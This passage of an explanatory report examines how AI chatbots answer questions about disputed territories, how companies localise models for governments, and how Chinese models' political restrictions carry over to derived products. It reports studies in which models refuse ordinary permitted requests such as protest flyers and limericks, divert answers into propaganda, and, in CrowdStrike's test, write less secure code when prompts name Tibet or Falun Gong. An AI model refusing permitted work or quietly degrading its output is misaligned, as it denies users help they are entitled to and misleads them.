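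Three Chinese models scored lower in English than in Chinese, whereas Guey and colleagues' finding that models lean towards China in Mandarin would suggest the reverse. Ko suspects that their developers tuned them to promote Beijing's position abroad, but the evidence for this is weak. For Qwen 2.5 and Kimi, the difference is a single question. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English and none the other way round, a difference that is narrowly significant on Ko's statistical test. On an exact test, which is more suitable for so few questions, the probability of a split at least that uneven by chance is 12.5%. The script may also have raised the Chinese scores, since Traditional Chinese could lead a model towards what it learned from Taiwanese text. Ko did not test Simplified Chinese, which the mainland uses.

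A larger problem is that the benchmark mixes questions of fact with questions of diplomatic recognition, and CAISI's test may do the same. Anyone can check who governs Taiwan, who its president is, which government issues its passports, where that government sits and when it celebrates its National Day. Four of Ko's ten questions are of this kind.

"Is Taiwan a country?" is different because the answer depends on what makes a state. On one view, a state needs a population, a territory, a government and the ability to conduct foreign relations, and Taiwan arguably has all four. On another, a state also needs recognition by other states, and few recognize Taiwan. The questions about which country Taiwan belongs to and the request to introduce it "as a country" raise the same issue. A model could answer the remaining three questions, on political status, relations with China and the independence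 movement, by describing who holds which view.

Under Ko's rule, a model could fail for taking no position on sovereignty, as the United States does. It could also fail for accurately reporting that Beijing calls Taiwan a province of China, because the rule as written makes no exception for attributed claims. The benchmark measures agreement with Taipei's position, much as a test with the opposite list of phrases would measure agreement with Beijing's.

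The zeros are still informative, because DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max had to fail the factual questions as well to score zero. Qwen3 Max failed them partly because the service returned an error when Ko asked for the date of Taiwan's National Day. R1 may sometimes have given the right fact but failed because it added a slogan. Separate scores for fact, recognition and slogans would distinguish these failures, and other researchers could calculate those scores from the answers Ko has published.

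### Dokdo and the word "disputed"

South Korea controls the islets of Dokdo, which Japan claims and calls Takeshima. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models about the dispute in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. They put the question to each model in four forms per language: an open question, one that told it to answer as a historian, a true-or-false statement and a choice between the two countries. Of the 16 answers from Bllossom, a Korean model, 12 favored Korea and one favored Japan. Some answers from Rakuten's Japanese model favored Korea and others favored Japan.

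The form of the question strongly affected the answers. Across the study's four East Asian disputes, Bllossom gave a neutral or unusable answer to 12 of 16 open questions, but when it had to choose between two countries, it always chose one. The study tested small models that are now old, so its figures are weak evidence about current products. They do show a limitation of BorderLines, which instructed GPT-4 to always select a country and avoid saying "Unknown". A test like this can find a preference that users would rarely see when asking ordinary questions.

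A neutral answer can also offend. In January 2024 Seo Kyung-deok, a professor in Seoul who campaigns on the issue, complained to OpenAI that ChatGPT called Dokdo disputed territory (Asia Business Daily, *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"... Seokyeongdeok says "Nonsense answer"*). Seo did not accept that a dispute exists. To someone with that view, listing both South Korea's and Japan's claims already concedes something to Japan.

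In October 2025, Seo found a much clearer error in the AI search of Naver, South Korea's largest web portal. When users searched for "Japanese territory", it listed Dokdo, the Northern Territories (Japan's name for the southern Kurils) and the Senkaku Islands, according to Financial News' *Naver AI Labels Dokdo as Japanese Territory?* (2025). Japan controls only the Senkakus. The answer came from Japan's foreign ministry, so a Korean company's product presented one claimant's position as fact without anyone in Korea choosing to do so.

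Naver corrected the result, according to Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo*. Seo wanted Koreans to keep publishing information about Dokdo in many languages so that AI systems would answer accurately. If Japan did the same, a search-based chatbot's answer might depend on which country's pages ranked higher.

### What each kind of answer leaves out

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which used an AI model to compare state-controlled media, found that Russian outlets cited 96.77% support and historical ties to Russia when describing the 2014 referendum in Crimea, while Ukrainian outlets described the referendum as a violation of international law. A model that learned from only one of these sources could repeat its claims to readers who would have no reason to question them.

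| Kind of answer | What it tells a reader about Crimea | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's position | Moscow reported overwhelming support in a referendum | Russian troops already held the peninsula, and most states rejected the result |
| Ukraine's position | The annexation was illegal and Crimea is Ukrainian | Russia governs it in practice |
| List of claims | Both countries claim Crimea | Who controls it, and how much support each claim has |
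| Effective control | Russia has governed Crimea since 2014 | Whether it had any right to take it |
| International law | In 2014, 100 states backed Ukraine's borders at the UN and 11 voted against | Whose police and courts a resident has to deal with |
| Refusal | Nothing | Everything the reader asked about |

The best short answer about Crimea covers both control and law: Russia has governed it since 2014, but most states regard it as part of Ukraine. GPT-4 came close to this in 2023. Its Russian answer began with "Russia" and its Ukrainian answer with "Ukraine", but both then mentioned the annexation and the international community's rejection of it. BorderLines counted the two answers as contradictory because it scored only the country each one chose. The difference in that choice was real, and a hurried reader might notice nothing else, but the explanations were much more alike than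 the scores suggest.

This combination works less well for Kashmir, where there is no comparable vote on who should have the whole region. A model would have to explain which part each country controls and what each claims. Even that could cause trouble in India, where the map law requires maps to show the official borders. A good answer about Taiwan would say that its elected government runs the island, that Beijing claims it and that few states formally recognise it. That answer might fail Ko's benchmark, and China's regulator might also object to it.

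Some developers now write their preferred kind of answer into safety training. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred open models, includes instructions for generating training examples about sovereignty disputes. The examples should be balanced, avoid charged language and "fairly represent the country's legal, historical, or strategic claims". If the model cannot follow the guidelines safely and accurately, it must refuse. The excerpted rules do not specify which country's claims the model should represent, although a sovereignty dispute usually involves at least two countries.

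## What do AI companies do when governments' demands conflict?

A company that sells the same chatbot in two countries with a border dispute may find that no answer about the disputed land is legal in both. In an invented example, Arvenia and Belmark both claim the Tarn valley, which Arvenia governs. Each country's law requires any answer about who owns the valley to name that country alone.

Answering "Arvenia" breaks Belmark's law, answering "Belmark" breaks Arvenia's, and naming both countries breaks both laws. The accurate neutral answer, that Arvenia governs the valley and both countries claim it, is also illegal in both places, so the chatbot can comply with both laws only by saying nothing.

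Small changes to the laws would alter this result. If each country banned only the statement that the valley belongs to its rival, the neutral answer would be legal in both. If each also required chatbots to answer questions about the valley, refusing to answer would be illegal too. India's map law resembles the example, and China's limit on refusing ordinary questions about geography is closer to the stricter version, in which chatbots must answer.

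The company has five main options. In the table, "full account" means the neutral answer.

| What the company does | User in Arvenia | User in Belmark | User in a third country | Legal in both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out of both countries | No service | No service | Full account | Yes |
| Offers country versions | "Arvenia" | "Belmark" | Full account | Yes |
| Puts a local partner's filter over the model | Arvenia's claim or a blocked reply | Belmark's claim or a blocked reply | Full account | Only if the filters miss nothing |
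| Gives one neutral answer everywhere | Full account | Full account | Full account | No, illegal in both |
| Declines the subject everywhere | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |

The neutral answer serves all three users best, but it is the only option certain to break both laws. Declining everywhere is legal but denies an answer to people in the third country, whose government made no demand. Giving each country its own version means telling Arvenians and Belmarkers opposite things, and the company must decide whose law applies to a Belmarker on holiday in Arvenia. It may not end the dispute either, as when Apple's map of Crimea for users in Russia drew complaints from people outside Russia.

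### Staying out

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there from using its API. Anthropic went further in September 2025 and stopped selling to companies under Chinese control, wherever they operate. It cited the risk that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help its military. Neither company gave censorship as its reason. Google was more explicit about censorship in 2010, when it stopped filtering its search results in mainland China and redirected users to its Hong Kong site.

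People in the excluded country lose the most, because they have to use a domestic service or find a way around the block. The company gives up a large market, but it doesn't have to pass a political examination and can sell one product everywhere else. An American company that has never altered a model for Beijing also has an easy answer when a federal agency asks about changes made for other governments.

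Companies that leave a country rarely cut off all access to their models. After OpenAI blocked access from China, Microsoft said that eligible business customers there could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud service in other regions.

### A version for one country

OpenAI has published fairly specific rules on what a local version may change. Its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions on five levels: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in conversation, but a hint in the user's request can override a guideline, such as one on swearing. In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation should never override anything above the guideline level. Objectivity is a user-level default, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), so localisation should not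 override it in these products.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) states the rule more plainly, saying that a local version may sound different but must give users the same facts with the same balance. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected reply what type of information is missing and why. It will also identify any added information. The document's example of a local version is a pilot for students in Estonia, which uses the country's curriculum and teaching methods.

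A curriculum is an easy case, because no other government is likely to object to it. The difficult cases fall under the *Model Spec*'s exception for localisation "as it relates to legal compliance". In Arvenia, ChatGPT could omit Belmark's claim and tell the user that it had done so. This would improve on the online maps that changed borders without notice. But Arvenia might object to the notice too, since it reveals that another claim exists. OpenAI's documents do not explain what the company would do then.

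The protection also depends on who buys the product. OpenAI encourages but does not require developers who build on its models, and administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions, to follow the localisation rule. A developer can explicitly instruct a model to take a different point of view, within safety limits. An Arvenian ministry that built its own chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore probably have it give the Arvenian answer without breaking the rule. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises never to use hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity. It acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* describes.

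In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The limits on localisation seem to have survived. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the red-line principles, which contain those limits, unchanged. However, the root level now puts more emphasis on not breaking applicable laws. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work. Governments have no level of their own in this arrangement, but they can influence a model as customers or through the law.

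### What is confirmed about a ChatGPT for the Emirates

The United Arab Emirates may become the first serious test of these rules. On the day OpenAI published its approach to localisation, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an Emirati AI group, on a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*).

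OpenAI officials confirmed to Semafor that the version was for the Emirati government's own use. The claim that the UAE hopes the chatbot will follow the monarchy's political line comes from one unnamed person who worked on the project. It is evidence of what the UAE wanted, but OpenAI may not have agreed to it. Albergotti reported that the version "may" restrict content and that the two sides were still working out the details. OpenAI would adapt an existing model through post-training because building a new one would cost too much.

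Ordinary users in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content, and would see a notice whenever a restriction applied. The arrangement may fit OpenAI's rules, because a version for officials is probably not a consumer product and the ban on changing the balance of facts would not strictly apply to it. If officials used that version to write public information, citizens could read the government's position without seeing a notice.

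OpenAI has strong commercial reasons to grant the Emirati government's requests, even when they conflict with its published principles. Albergotti notes that MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought shares in OpenAI in October 2025, and that Abu Dhabi's money could be crucial to OpenAI's effort to raise another $50 billion. G42's chairman is the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* announced a partnership on AI infrastructure and said the UAE would be the first country to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

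### A local partner's filter

Apple offers ChatGPT with its AI features elsewhere, but ChatGPT is not available in mainland China, where Apple chose a Chinese partner. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025 that Apple would use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold there. Bloomberg reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that Apple's own models would run on the phone under a layer of Alibaba software that could censor their output. Neither company has published a description of that layer. A headline in the Chinese outlet Yicai about a completed filing in November 2026 suggests that regulators have accepted some version of the product, but it does not explain how the censorship works.

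A filter may not have been enough to get that acceptance. If the regulator applied China's standard as written, a model using Alibaba's filter would still have had to pass without it.

The partnership appeals to Apple because Alibaba is familiar with the regulator's demands and can keep the list of forbidden subjects up to date while Apple continues to sell phones. It also makes it harder for users to tell who removed an answer, since Apple can attribute the removal to Alibaba and Alibaba can attribute it to the law. The partnership brought demands from the US government as well. In May 2025 the New York Times reported that White House and congressional officials were scrutinising it, partly because they feared it would help Alibaba improve its models.

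### One answer for everyone, or none

Several companies say they want one balanced answer to political questions. Google's published approach to its Gemini app favours giving several viewpoints. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it reported that the refusal rate on debated political and social topics had fallen from 7% to below 2%. Osmonbekov notes that Anthropic reported a 94% score for Claude on Anthropic's own test of political even-handedness. The test compared requests from opposite sides of American politics, so the score is weak evidence of how Claude handles questions about disputed borders.

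A single answer for all countries is easy to maintain, and journalists cannot embarrass the company by comparing two versions. Users get the same facts everywhere, though sometimes with more hedging than the evidence warrants. But neutral answers can still draw complaints, as when ChatGPT's description of Dokdo as disputed angered a South Korean campaigner.

On elections, Google took the last option and declined the subject. In March 2024, shortly after the row over Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, the company said it was restricting which election questions Gemini would answer in India, and it applied similar limits in other countries. It described this as caution on an important topic. A refusal takes almost no effort to produce and is much less likely to cause such a row, but users could no longer get even uncontroversial information from Gemini, such as who was running.

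### The Oversight Board's test

Each of these options depends on a company being able to control where a restriction applies. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether models were already applying restrictive countries' speech norms to people elsewhere. Meta created the Board to review its decisions about posts on its platforms, and pays for it through a trust it does not manage. The study included one of Meta's models, and the results were unfavorable to the company. The Board says Meta had no part in the research.

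The researchers chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or do not enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). For each place, they named four targets: a leader, the leader's office, an institution and the government as a whole. They asked ten models from six companies for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about each target, then for three yes-or-no opinions and two texts that justified or joked about violence. They sent each request five times in March 2026, in English from Australia, and received 13,524 answers.

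The Board counted an answer as a refusal if the model explicitly declined or wrote a flyer that praised its target or stayed neutral. An AI classifier labelled the answers and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

The average refusal rates mentioned earlier, 34% for the restrictive countries and 14% for the freer ones, come from the requests for flyers and limericks. Refusals differed clearly between the two groups of countries only for these requests, and individual models varied widely around these averages.

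| Model | Refusals, freer countries | Refusals, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash; Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between AI models, countries and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for the restrictive countries. The raw percentages give a ratio of only about 3.2. The two figures are consistent because averaging over AI models as different as Claude and Grok shrinks an odds ratio. The direction of the difference is well supported, but its size is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, as one would expect with only ten countries.

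The models declined to give opinions 41% of the time for both groups of countries. They refused requests involving violence 94% of the time for the freer countries and 92% for the others. When they gave opinions, they were less likely to recommend supporting a restrictive government, and also less likely to identify good reasons to protest against one.

### Were the models obeying foreign laws?

The Board concludes that models can extend the reach of restrictive laws to countries where the same speech is legal. Its example is a group in Brisbane that wants a flyer for a protest about events in China. The study supports part of this conclusion. The user was in Australia, most of the computers were in the United States, and the researchers had switched off the cloud companies' extra filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves.

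But the flyer request described a protest in China or Thailand, where handing out the flyer could get someone arrested, and did not mention Australia. A model may have refused because the flyer could endanger a protester there. The limerick is a better test of the Board's claim because the request does not place anyone in danger. Most models refused limericks less often than flyers. Asking for a flyer for a protest in Brisbane would test the claim directly.

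Two of the Board's results also fit poorly with the idea that models follow speech laws. Turkey punishes insults to its president with prison, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten places, although it has no comparable restrictions in force. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests for critical material about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four freer countries, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% and 7.5%. (Several other rows in that breakdown seem to name the wrong model, since their rates don't match those elsewhere in the report.) Anthropic's models may have learned to treat Taiwan as a delicate subject whether or not a law protects its leaders.

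Training text is another possible cause, but the state-media effect that Waight and colleagues found appeared mostly when users wrote in the country's own language, and the Board used English. Llama 4 Maverick's answers also count against a simple propaganda effect. Whenever it gave a clear answer about whether to support a restrictive government or leader, it advised against doing so, nearly always citing human rights. Yet it also said there were no good reasons to protest against many of the same authorities. A model that had learned to repeat official praise would be unlikely to condemn those governments, but one trained on thousands of English-language reports of arrested protesters might well condemn them and still say there was no good reason to protest.

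The models' explanations for their answers suggest the same thing, though the Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. Of 232 answers that advised against protesting in the restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of 145 such answers about the freer ones. DeepSeek's models, by contrast, seem to favour China's government in particular. DeepSeek-V3 gave an opinion favourable to China's authorities in all 60 of its answers about them, and R1 did so in 84% of its 56.

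Companies may also have trained their models to apply company rules too broadly. The Board notes that all six developers tell users not to break local laws, and a model trained to respect that condition could apply it to a law that does not bind the user. Models often did not consistently follow the rules they cited. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to write a flyer about Erdoğan on the grounds that it made no such material about any political figure "regardless of country", but it wrote all five flyers about King Charles.

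The study covers few prompts, one language and particular versions of the models. It reached them through a programming interface, so it does not show what people see in the companies' own apps. The Board suspects that weak differences come from training text and consistent ones from post-training. This is plausible, but the study did not test it and cannot separate the possible causes.

It recommends that companies disclose governments' requests to change a model's output, publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law, and tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. Osmonbekov reports that Meta declined to comment on the findings and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did not reply. The notices OpenAI has promised would meet part of the last recommendation, by telling users when ChatGPT omits material because of a law. They would not cover a refusal like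 the "I can't help with that" that Llama often gave a user in Australia. No law required that refusal, and the developer may not know what caused it.

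## Do one country's restrictions travel with its models?

Whether a Chinese restriction reaches a user in Brazil or Japan depends mainly on where the developer put it. An output filter affects only people who use the provider's own app, website or programming interface. A restriction added in post-training changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its answers, so everyone who downloads the model gets the restriction too. Liu and colleagues point out that such restrictions carry over to every later copy and adaptation.

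A foreign company that downloaded DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, got its restrictions too, but one that downloaded Alibaba's QwQ-32B, from the same period, avoided most of them. Naseh and colleagues gave a downloaded copy of QwQ the 10,030 questions that R1 would not answer properly, and it clearly refused only 13. They found the same model much stricter on Alibaba's website but give no figure.

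Even R1's restrictions depended on the task. When Naseh and colleagues had it summarise or translate 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, they found no sign of censorship. A company that used R1 only for translation could therefore miss restrictions that the developer of a question-answering chatbot would notice quickly.

### Using a Chinese chatbot from abroad

Many people abroad use the provider's own service, which includes its filter. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press-freedom organisation Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen more than 100 questions on about 30 topics. It used accounts set to New York, with the language set to simplified Chinese.

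DeepSeek began to list China's Nobel laureates, but the whole answer disappeared when it reached Liu Xiaobo's name. Its comparison of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin also disappeared. Asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave two nearly identical answers that praised China's judiciary as independent and never named her. Qwen called reports of camps for Uyghurs "baseless speculation". The results in English, French and Japanese were almost the same.

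Reporters Without Borders gives examples rather than counts. One question was about its own press-freedom ranking, which Ernie dismissed as the work of a Western political instrument. The restrictions evidently still applied in the New York setting, but the test cannot show how a company would treat a version designed for foreign customers.

*Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project study written with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, compared how Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking answered the same questions on the company's international website and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On Hugging Face, without web access, the model mostly repeated official positions. On Moonshot's website, it gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, using sources such as Human Rights Watch. On other subjects, the website began an answer from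 foreign sources and then replaced it with a refusal.

The researchers think web search explains the more balanced answers. If so, a developer who downloads Kimi loses both Moonshot's filter and the search results that had been correcting the model.

### Questions about other countries

Most tests of Chinese models use questions about China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, instead asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to press freedom, ethnic minorities and each country's position on the war in Ukraine. The study asked them in English in early April 2026 and in Mandarin at the end of the month.

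Anthropic's Claude scored each answer from 0 to 3 for irrelevant material about China. A 2 meant such material displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant the answer barely addressed the country the question was about. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi wrote one sentence about Australia and then praised the Chinese Communist Party's leadership and China's commitment to peaceful development.

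In English, just under 10% of the answers about countries other than Taiwan (551 of 5,760) scored 2 or 3. About two-thirds of those were complete diversions. Questions on food, history and education almost never led to these scores, so the overall rate understates the rate on political subjects. The table gives the share of answers that scored 2 or 3.

| Model | Ten most sensitive topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | Countries' policies on Taiwan, English | All questions about Taiwan itself |
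|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 86% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% | 50% |

Qwen was the strictest model on Taiwan and one of the more lenient on everything else. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, it began by saying that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China. More than half of its English-language diversions across the ten topics must have come from the one question about countries' Taiwan policies.

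In the CEIAS test, the country in the question made little difference, whether friendly or hostile to Beijing. But when Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek, it refused most requests about China and few about other countries. Liu and colleagues asked for practical help with particular policies, whereas CEIAS used general terms such as "human rights" and "political opposition", which may be more like the questions that Chinese companies train their models to handle.

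The Taiwan-policy column is probably the least reliable. Some governments, such as Pakistan's, endorse Beijing's position, so an accurate account of their policy would sound much like an official Chinese statement, and an AI grader could confuse the two. The author also asked each question only once per language.

A larger uncertainty is how much of the behavior CEIAS observed comes from the models' weights. CEIAS tested what a customer of OpenRouter might receive. OpenRouter passes requests to various hosting companies, which may add instructions or run modified versions of the models. *Guided Intelligence* found that one DeepSeek model gave different mixtures of stock and detailed answers depending on the host. CEIAS plausibly attributes the diversions to China's regulations, but its experiment cannot test that because it compared only Chinese models.

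### Weaker restrictions in English

GLM-5's jump from 8% to 62% is the clearest sign that a restriction can be present in a model and still rarely affect English speakers. Image-reading models show a similar difference. Yang and colleagues found that Chinese ones advanced the Chinese government's account in 7.1% of English answers and 18.7% of Chinese answers, compared with 1.6% and 6.4% for the two non-Chinese models. A Chinese model answering in English was about as likely to advance that account as a non-Chinese model answering in Chinese. CAISI's scores for Kimi also fell sharply in languages other than Chinese. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* found that Chinese models resemble Americans on general moral values in both English and Chinese.

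Models also differ a great deal. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took its topics from Wikipedia's article tree and used the French model Mistral as a neutral standard. Qwen3-32B scored far lower on bias than MiniMax-M2.7. Yet *Guided Intelligence*, which focused on the subjects most sensitive to Beijing, found that a Qwen3 model refused questions and repeated official language, especially in English. The model defended Chinese policy in Xinjiang when answering in English but cited Amnesty International's criticisms in Thai and Hindi.

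These results are hard to reconcile with Reporters Without Borders' finding that language made almost no difference. The most likely reason is that Reporters Without Borders tested the companies' own services, where a filter can block a name in any language. It also chose the subjects on which Chinese companies have the strongest reasons to be strict. In any case, less restricted answers in English are not much help to a Chinese speaker in Singapore or Vancouver.

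### Less secure computer code

Political training may also affect work that has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1. It tested 121 versions of a line that told the model whom it was working for, with five attempts at each task. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model directly, so DeepSeek's own filter cannot explain the results.

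Without any added wording, 19% of the programs were vulnerable to attack. When the added wording mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43% relative to the original rate, which CrowdStrike describes as almost 50%.

Each version of the line produced 250 programs, so the Tibet result means that 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern, because mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, also led to significantly less secure code. The Tibet result would be weak evidence on its own, since the worst of 121 wordings could produce 20 extra vulnerable programs by chance. An AI model judged the programs, and it was 91% accurate on a sample of 85 that a person also scored.

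R1 refused outright to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. R1 often planned the program in detail in its reasoning before refusing in its final answer.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to sabotage anyone. It suggests that training on the Party's values taught the model to associate these names with something bad, which then lowered the quality of unrelated work. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation, but Naseh and colleagues' training experiment makes it more believable. The small model that learned to censor Taiwan also censored other Chinese subjects more often and began to skip its reasoning on questions about physics, chemistry and biology.

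CrowdStrike found the same weakness, often in a stronger form, in a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. That model had censored only 0.15% of the political questions in the test by Naseh and colleagues, so a buyer who checked it for political refusals would have found almost nothing wrong.

The company has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection against insecure software, and the article ends by inviting readers to try its products. Other laboratories can check the finding, since R1's weights are public and the article describes how the prompts were worded.

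### What R1 1776 changed

In February 2025 the Californian AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1 named after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. According to China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025), the company hired experts to look for pro-government bias and built the training data around 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity describes the model as unbiased, accurate and factual (*R1 1776*).

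An example in eWeek shows the intended change. When asked how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia, the original R1 avoided the financial question and restated China's claim to the island. R1 1776 gave a financial analysis that included the risk of Chinese retaliation against American companies.

Naseh and colleagues independently tested R1 1776 and found no censorship in its answers to their 10,030 questions. They then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with answers they had managed to get from the original R1. Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more accurate. One picked the original's answer in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58.2%.

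One answer from R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to the AI judge, he was neither, though he did sign the charter. Both errors connect him more closely with events that China censors. This single example does not establish a pattern, but retraining a model to discuss such events could plausibly make it mention them where they do not belong.

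The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers compared R1 1776 with a method of their own and relied on AI judges for the facts. They also treated OpenAI's o3-mini as relatively unbiased, and reported that the original's answers were closer to o3-mini's in about 70% of cases. Agreement with an American model is a poor measure of neutrality.

*Guided Intelligence* tested several other retrained Chinese models and concluded that retraining had not entirely removed official influence from any of them. It also cites research in which restrictions reappeared when developers compressed a retrained model to run on cheaper computers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) sensibly describes R1's censorship as more than a surface layer over a neutral model, but not permanent.

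### Products that start from a Chinese model

Nobody can count the products that have inherited these restrictions, because the usual open licences do not require developers to name the model they started from. *Guided Intelligence* gives adoption figures up to November 2025, now a year old. Qwen models were the basis for 39% of the adapted models developers created on Hugging Face in the first half of 2025, and their total downloads passed those of Meta's Llama that autumn.

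Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had more than 9.5 million downloads in October and November 2025, and developers had used it to build over 2,800 other models, including a Brazilian legal research tool and a chatbot for Ugandan languages. CEPA attributes this one model's figures to the whole Qwen family, which would greatly understate Qwen's popularity. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may serve a million people from a single copy.

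The study tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese and some building on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official influence. The standard was demanding, since a single slanted answer was enough to fail. The study also had no comparison group of Western models. Qwen2.5 itself seemed fairly open and could discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages.

The Japanese company Abeja, which has received Japanese government grants for its AI development, built a model on Qwen2.5. When researchers asked the model in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, it listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials. In one answer it wrote that Alibaba Cloud had developed it and that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. It acknowledged Japan's control of the Senkaku Islands when the question used only the Japanese name, but when the question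 also included the Chinese name, it contradicted Japan's government by calling the islands inalienable Chinese territory.

### Two governments' requirements in one model

A developer can add a second country's restrictions without removing the first country's. The Malaysian company Zetrix built NurAI, a chatbot for Muslims in Malaysia and Indonesia, on DeepSeek-V3. In English it gave a balanced history of Taiwan, but the same question with a misplaced apostrophe got Beijing's standard wording. When asked in Malay about supporting Taiwan's democracy, it objected that an Islamic perspective recognises the one-China principle. Its answers on gay rights followed religious teaching, and in Malay and Indonesian they urged users to reform themselves. When asked who owns an area of land that China, Malaysia and Indonesia contest, it gave different answers in different languages.

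Other developers seem to have added protection for their own governments. A university in the United Arab Emirates built K2 Think on Qwen2.5. In English the model described abuses in prisons that the UAE ran in Yemen, but in Arabic it called the same information unreliable. Indian companies' versions of DeepSeek refused questions about Narendra Modi's democratic record. These tests cannot show whether anyone in either government asked for these responses.

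Russia may soon combine two sets of requirements by law, since its "national" models may contain foreign components. Russian businesses already build on Qwen and DeepSeek, according to Denuo. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) reports that tests by the newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found that Yandex, T-Bank, the telephone company MTS and the online shop Wildberries had all built their main models on Qwen. Of the five models tested, only Sber's GigaChat had a different origin.

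The restrictions these products inherited, if any, probably depend on which version of Qwen they started from. MTS built on Qwen 2.5, while T-Bank's model and Yandex's Alice AI started from Qwen3 models. *Guided Intelligence* found clearer signs of official control in the Qwen3 model it tested than in Qwen 2.5. bne IntelliNews doesn't report any tests of how the Russian models answer questions about China, so inherited restrictions are possible but unconfirmed.

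The planned Russian examination is unlikely to remove China's restrictions from a model. Russia officially agrees that Taiwan is part of China, so an examiner would have no reason to object to a model that recited Beijing's wording. China has never recognised Crimea as Russian, so the developer would have to train the model to give Russia's answer on that subject. Answers about the war in Ukraine may need less training. CEPA describes an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome in which DeepSeek answered seven questions about the war largely accurately in English and Ukrainian, but endorsed Kremlin talking points or added misleading details in several of its Russian replies.

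## Does the word safety hide a political choice?

In China, a chatbot for the public must display a filing number, which shows users that it went through a safety assessment but not what the assessment found. Suppose two models each give acceptable answers to 95% of the test questions. One fails the rest by revealing private phone numbers, the other by calling Taiwan a country. Both pass and look equally safe to the public.

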